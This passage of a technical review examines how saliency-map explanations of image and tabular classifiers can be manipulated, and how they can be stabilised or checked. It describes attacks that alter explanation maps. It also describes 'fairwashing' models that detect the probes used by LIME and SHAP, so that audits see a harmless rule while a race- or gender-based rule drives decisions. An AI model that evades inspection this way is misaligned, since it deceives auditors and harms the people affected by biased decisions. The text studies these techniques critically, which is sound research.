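
‖h(x + d) − t‖² + γ‖g(x + d) − g(x)‖²,

where h is the map, t the desired map, g the model's outputs and γ a constant that balances the two terms. They altered a picture of a dog so that its map matched that of a cat. They tested six explanation methods on 100 images each. Every image kept its label, and the median change in the outputs was about 0.001.

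Both attacks are digital, use the model's weights and take hundreds of steps per image. They also leave the label correct, whereas an attacker trying to deceive an analyst would need to change the label and keep a reassuring map. Replacing g(x) in the formula with the outputs for a wrong label would describe such an attack, but neither paper tests it.

Explanations can change even without an attacker. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018), slight noise on handwritten digits barely changed the predicted probability but considerably changed the explanations, especially those from LIME and occlusion. For text, *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (2021) used word swaps to change LIME and integrated-gradients explanations for three language models, including one trained adversarially.

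### The role of curvature

A gradient saliency map shows the slope of the model's score with respect to each pixel, so the map changes only where the score function curves. For a small input change d, the gradient changes by approximately Hd, where the Hessian H is the matrix of the score's second derivatives. A linear model has no curvature, so its saliency map is the same for every image.

Suppose a model's score is the larger of two pixel values, which a ReLU network can compute exactly. At values of 1.01 and 1.00, the gradient is (1, 0), because only the first pixel affects the score. If an attacker lowers the first by 0.01 and raises the second by 0.01, the score is still 1.01, but the gradient becomes (0, 1), so a gradient-based explanation highlights the second pixel instead of the first.

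A deep ReLU network has a great many such kinks. Dombrowski and colleagues consider the surface formed by all images that give the same output. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface, so a sharp bend in the surface makes the gradient turn quickly. They prove a bound for networks that use softplus, a smooth version of ReLU given by (1/β)ln(1 + e^(βz)), where a larger β makes the bend sharper. If h is the gradient rescaled to length 1, then

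‖h(x') − h(x)‖ ≤ β·C·s,

where C depends on the weights and s is the distance between the two images along the surface. That distance can be much greater than the straight-line distance, so the bound allows very different maps for images that look the same.

The formula also suggests a remedy, which is to keep the model unchanged but compute the map from a copy of it that uses softplus with β near 1. In the two-pixel example with β = 1, the gradient is about (0.502, 0.498) before the change and (0.498, 0.502) after it. In the researchers' tests, smoothing recovered the original maps from manipulated images, and attacks designed against smoothed maps were much less effective. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of many noisy copies of an image, gave similar protection but typically needed 10 to 50 times as many gradient computations.

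Ghorbani and colleagues illustrate the effect of dimension with a model that applies one non-linear function to w·x. As in the linear argument, many small changes to the input add up, so the gradient can change a lot. But every entry of the gradient changes by the same proportion, so the map stays the same after the rescaling they use. The map can change only if the model has at least two directions of weights, as in the example of the larger pixel. Their evidence from real networks does not depend on this illustration.

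### A correct map of an unstable model

Both maps in the two-pixel example are correct, because a different pixel affects the score in each case. Ghorbani and colleagues make the same point about their own results, where gradient saliency correctly measures the model's sensitivity at each image and the maps differ because the network is fragile. An unstable map may therefore give someone concerned with evasion useful information about the model.

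However, a map that is correct for tiny changes can mislead about the larger ones an attacker may make. When the two pixels have values of 1.01 and 1.00, the second has a gradient of zero, yet raising it by 0.1 raises the score by 0.09. The smoothed map gives both pixels almost equal importance, which is wrong for a change of 0.001 but more accurate for a change of 0.1. The appropriate amount of smoothing therefore depends on the perturbation budget.

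This defence of unstable maps is weaker for LIME, because some of the variation in its maps may come from random sampling. Running LIME several times on the same image would show how much.

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, tried to separate instability in the explanation method from instability in the model. They compared maps only for inputs to which the model gives the same label and a similar raw score. For each test picture, they trained an image generator to produce such inputs, then averaged the L2 distance between the maps. They did this for a well-trained and a badly trained network on each of three datasets. On CIFAR-10, the two networks were 83.9% and 56.9% accurate.

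Their measure ranked the explanation methods in the same order for both networks, which supports the claim that some methods are less stable than others regardless of the model. An older measure, based on nearby training images, gave a different order for each network, ranking integrated gradients last for the good CIFAR-10 network but fourth for the bad one.

The measure is not conclusive, though, because a model can have different slopes at two inputs that give the same output. It would count the change of map in the two-pixel example as a fault of gradient saliency, although both images have a score of 1.01 and both maps are right. As defined, it also penalises a method for producing larger numbers, and it would give a perfect result to a method that returned the same map for every image. The model may also respond quite differently to the inputs being compared. For the paper's example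 images, the raw score could differ by up to 5, which changes the odds of a class by a factor of about 150 if the other scores stay the same. The experiment also varied the networks' accuracy, not their resistance to attack. Comparing ordinary and adversarially trained networks of the same design would be a more direct test.

Kiourti and colleagues also measured fidelity, which is how closely the drop in the model's score after removing sets of pixels matches the drop their attribution scores suggest. SmoothGrad was the second most stable method but had the lowest fidelity, while integrated gradients was less stable and had higher fidelity. A user who chooses the most stable map may therefore get one that describes the model less accurately.

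### Models built to pass an inspection

A dishonest supplier could build a model whose explanations look harmless. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, demonstrated this with data about people. The altered inputs that LIME and SHAP use often look unlike real data. The researchers trained a simple detector to recognise them and built a model of the form

e(x) = f(x) if x looks real, and ψ(x) otherwise.

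Here f is a biased rule that uses only race or gender, and ψ is a rule that uses an unrelated feature. The table shows how often the disguise removed the sensitive feature from first place in the explanation, and how often the disguised model still made the same decision as the biased rule.

| Dataset | Hidden from LIME | Same decision | Hidden from SHAP | Same decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (criminal defendants) | 100% | 100% | 84% | 91% |
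| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 100% | 85% | 80% |

The 100% result for SHAP overstates how well the disguise worked. If the harmless rule ψ agrees with the biased one half the time by chance, then 75% agreement between the disguised model and the biased rule means that ψ decided about half of the real cases, and SHAP's harmless explanation was correct for those. When ψ used two unrelated features instead of one, the disguise hid race from SHAP in only 67% of COMPAS cases and 71% of Communities and Crime cases.

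The supplier also has to know which method the inspection will use, since models disguised against LIME did not fool SHAP. In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) repeated the COMPAS experiment with nearly identical results and proposed multiplying the two methods' scores. The combined score was harder to fool, but they tested it only against detectors designed for LIME or SHAP separately. An adaptive attacker could exploit the multiplication, because a zero from either method makes the product zero. In one of Slack and colleagues' examples, the disguise changed LIME's score for race from −0.42 to 0.

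These experiments used tabular data, but a similar disguise might work for image classifiers, because a photograph with parts greyed out also looks unlike an ordinary photograph. Gradient methods can be manipulated in a different way. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proves that a developer can freely choose a model's derivatives in directions that lead away from the data, without changing the model's outputs on the data.

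If two pixels, x₁ and x₂, have the same value in every real image, the scores x₁ and 100x₁ − 99x₂ agree on all real images, but their gradients are (1, 0) and (100, −99). The gradient is therefore a poor explanation of how the model treats ordinary images. It still matters for evasion, because an attacker doesn't have to keep the two pixels equal. Raising x₁ by 0.01 and lowering x₂ by 0.01 raises the first score by 0.01 and the second by 1.99.

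### Training for more stable maps

Smoothing a saliency map leaves the model as fragile as before. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) tried to improve the maps by changing the model's training. They compared three kinds of network: ordinary ones, adversarially trained ones, and adversarially trained ones that also blur their internal feature maps at an early stage. They used Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and ImageNette (ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes).

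Adversarial training again made the maps sparser, and it also made them more stable when the researchers added random noise to the images. Blurring increased this stability further. A second measure, relative output stability, compares the change in the map with the change in the model's outputs, and lower values are better. The table gives its values for gradient saliency.

| Dataset and measure | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with blurring |
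|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, clean accuracy | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, output stability | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| CIFAR-10, output stability | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette, clean accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| ImageNette, output stability | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

Blurring recovered some of what adversarial training had lost on the second measure, but the ordinary networks still did best. The paper's main results show the same pattern for integrated gradients. A later table lists the blurred CIFAR-10 network at 4.16 instead of 4.36, which would make it slightly better than the ordinary network, at 4.25.

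The worse results after adversarial training may come from more stable outputs rather than more variable maps. If the same noise changes two models' maps by 10%, but changes the outputs of an ordinary model by 5 and those of a robust one by 1, the ratio of map change to output change is five times as large for the robust model.

On ImageNette, the network with blurring made about nine times as many errors on clean images as the ordinary one, and its robust accuracy was still only 13.5%. The trade-off was better on CIFAR-10, where clean accuracy fell by about 10 points and robust accuracy rose from 4.8% to 53.9%.

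### Do better-looking maps help people?

Bhusal and colleagues also showed gradient saliency maps from the three kinds of network to 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. Each student rated 60 maps on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating for whether a map gave enough information to understand the decision was 2.08 for ordinary networks, 2.99 for adversarially trained networks and 3.33 for networks with both adversarial training and blurring. Ratings of trust in the classification were 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14, respectively. When students compared the maps directly, 58% found the map from the network with both methods easiest to understand, 27% chose the one from the network with adversarial training alone and 15% chose the ordinary network's.

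The students expressed more trust in networks that were about 10 points less accurate on clean images from the same datasets. That trust may have been reasonable if attacks were likely, but the study measured whether the maps seemed convincing and did not ask the students to detect altered images or wrong labels. Adebayo and colleagues' tests show that a convincing map may have little to do with the model.

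To test whether maps help people rely on a model appropriately, a study would have to include wrong labels and count both the wrong labels people accept and the right ones they reject. Suppose an analyst checks 100 labels, 10 of them wrong because of an attack. Without maps, the analyst accepts eight wrong labels and rejects five right ones. With maps, the analyst accepts six wrong labels and rejects 14 right ones. The analyst therefore catches two more errors with maps but also rejects nine more right labels. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

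Such a study would also need enough attacked images to collect about 80 independent judgments of wrong labels with maps and 80 without. That would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 40% in the share of wrong labels that people reject. Computer vision students may also be poor substitutes for military analysts, who know more about vehicles and less about gradients.

### What to infer from a map

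If a saliency map for "truck" highlights a cloud, the model may rely on the sky, or someone may have altered the image. The map may also be unstable, or its method may highlight pixels that have little effect on the decision. An analyst can test some of these possibilities by covering the cloud and running the model again. If the score for "truck" falls sharply, the cloud affects the model's decision. If it does not, the analyst can recompute the map several times, adding different faint noise to the image each time. A highlight that moves while the label stays the same suggests an unstable map. If the label changes too, the image is close to a class boundary, which is a reason to check the original scene or another sensor.

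A map that highlights the truck is weaker evidence than it seems, because guided backpropagation could produce one even from a model with random weights, and an attacker who knows the model could make other methods produce one too. Even a correct gradient map concentrated on the truck mainly shows where an opponent could most usefully put paint or a patch. Once rescaled for display, the map does not show how much paint it would take to change the model's output, so the defender still has to attack the model or prove a limit on how much paint it can withstand.
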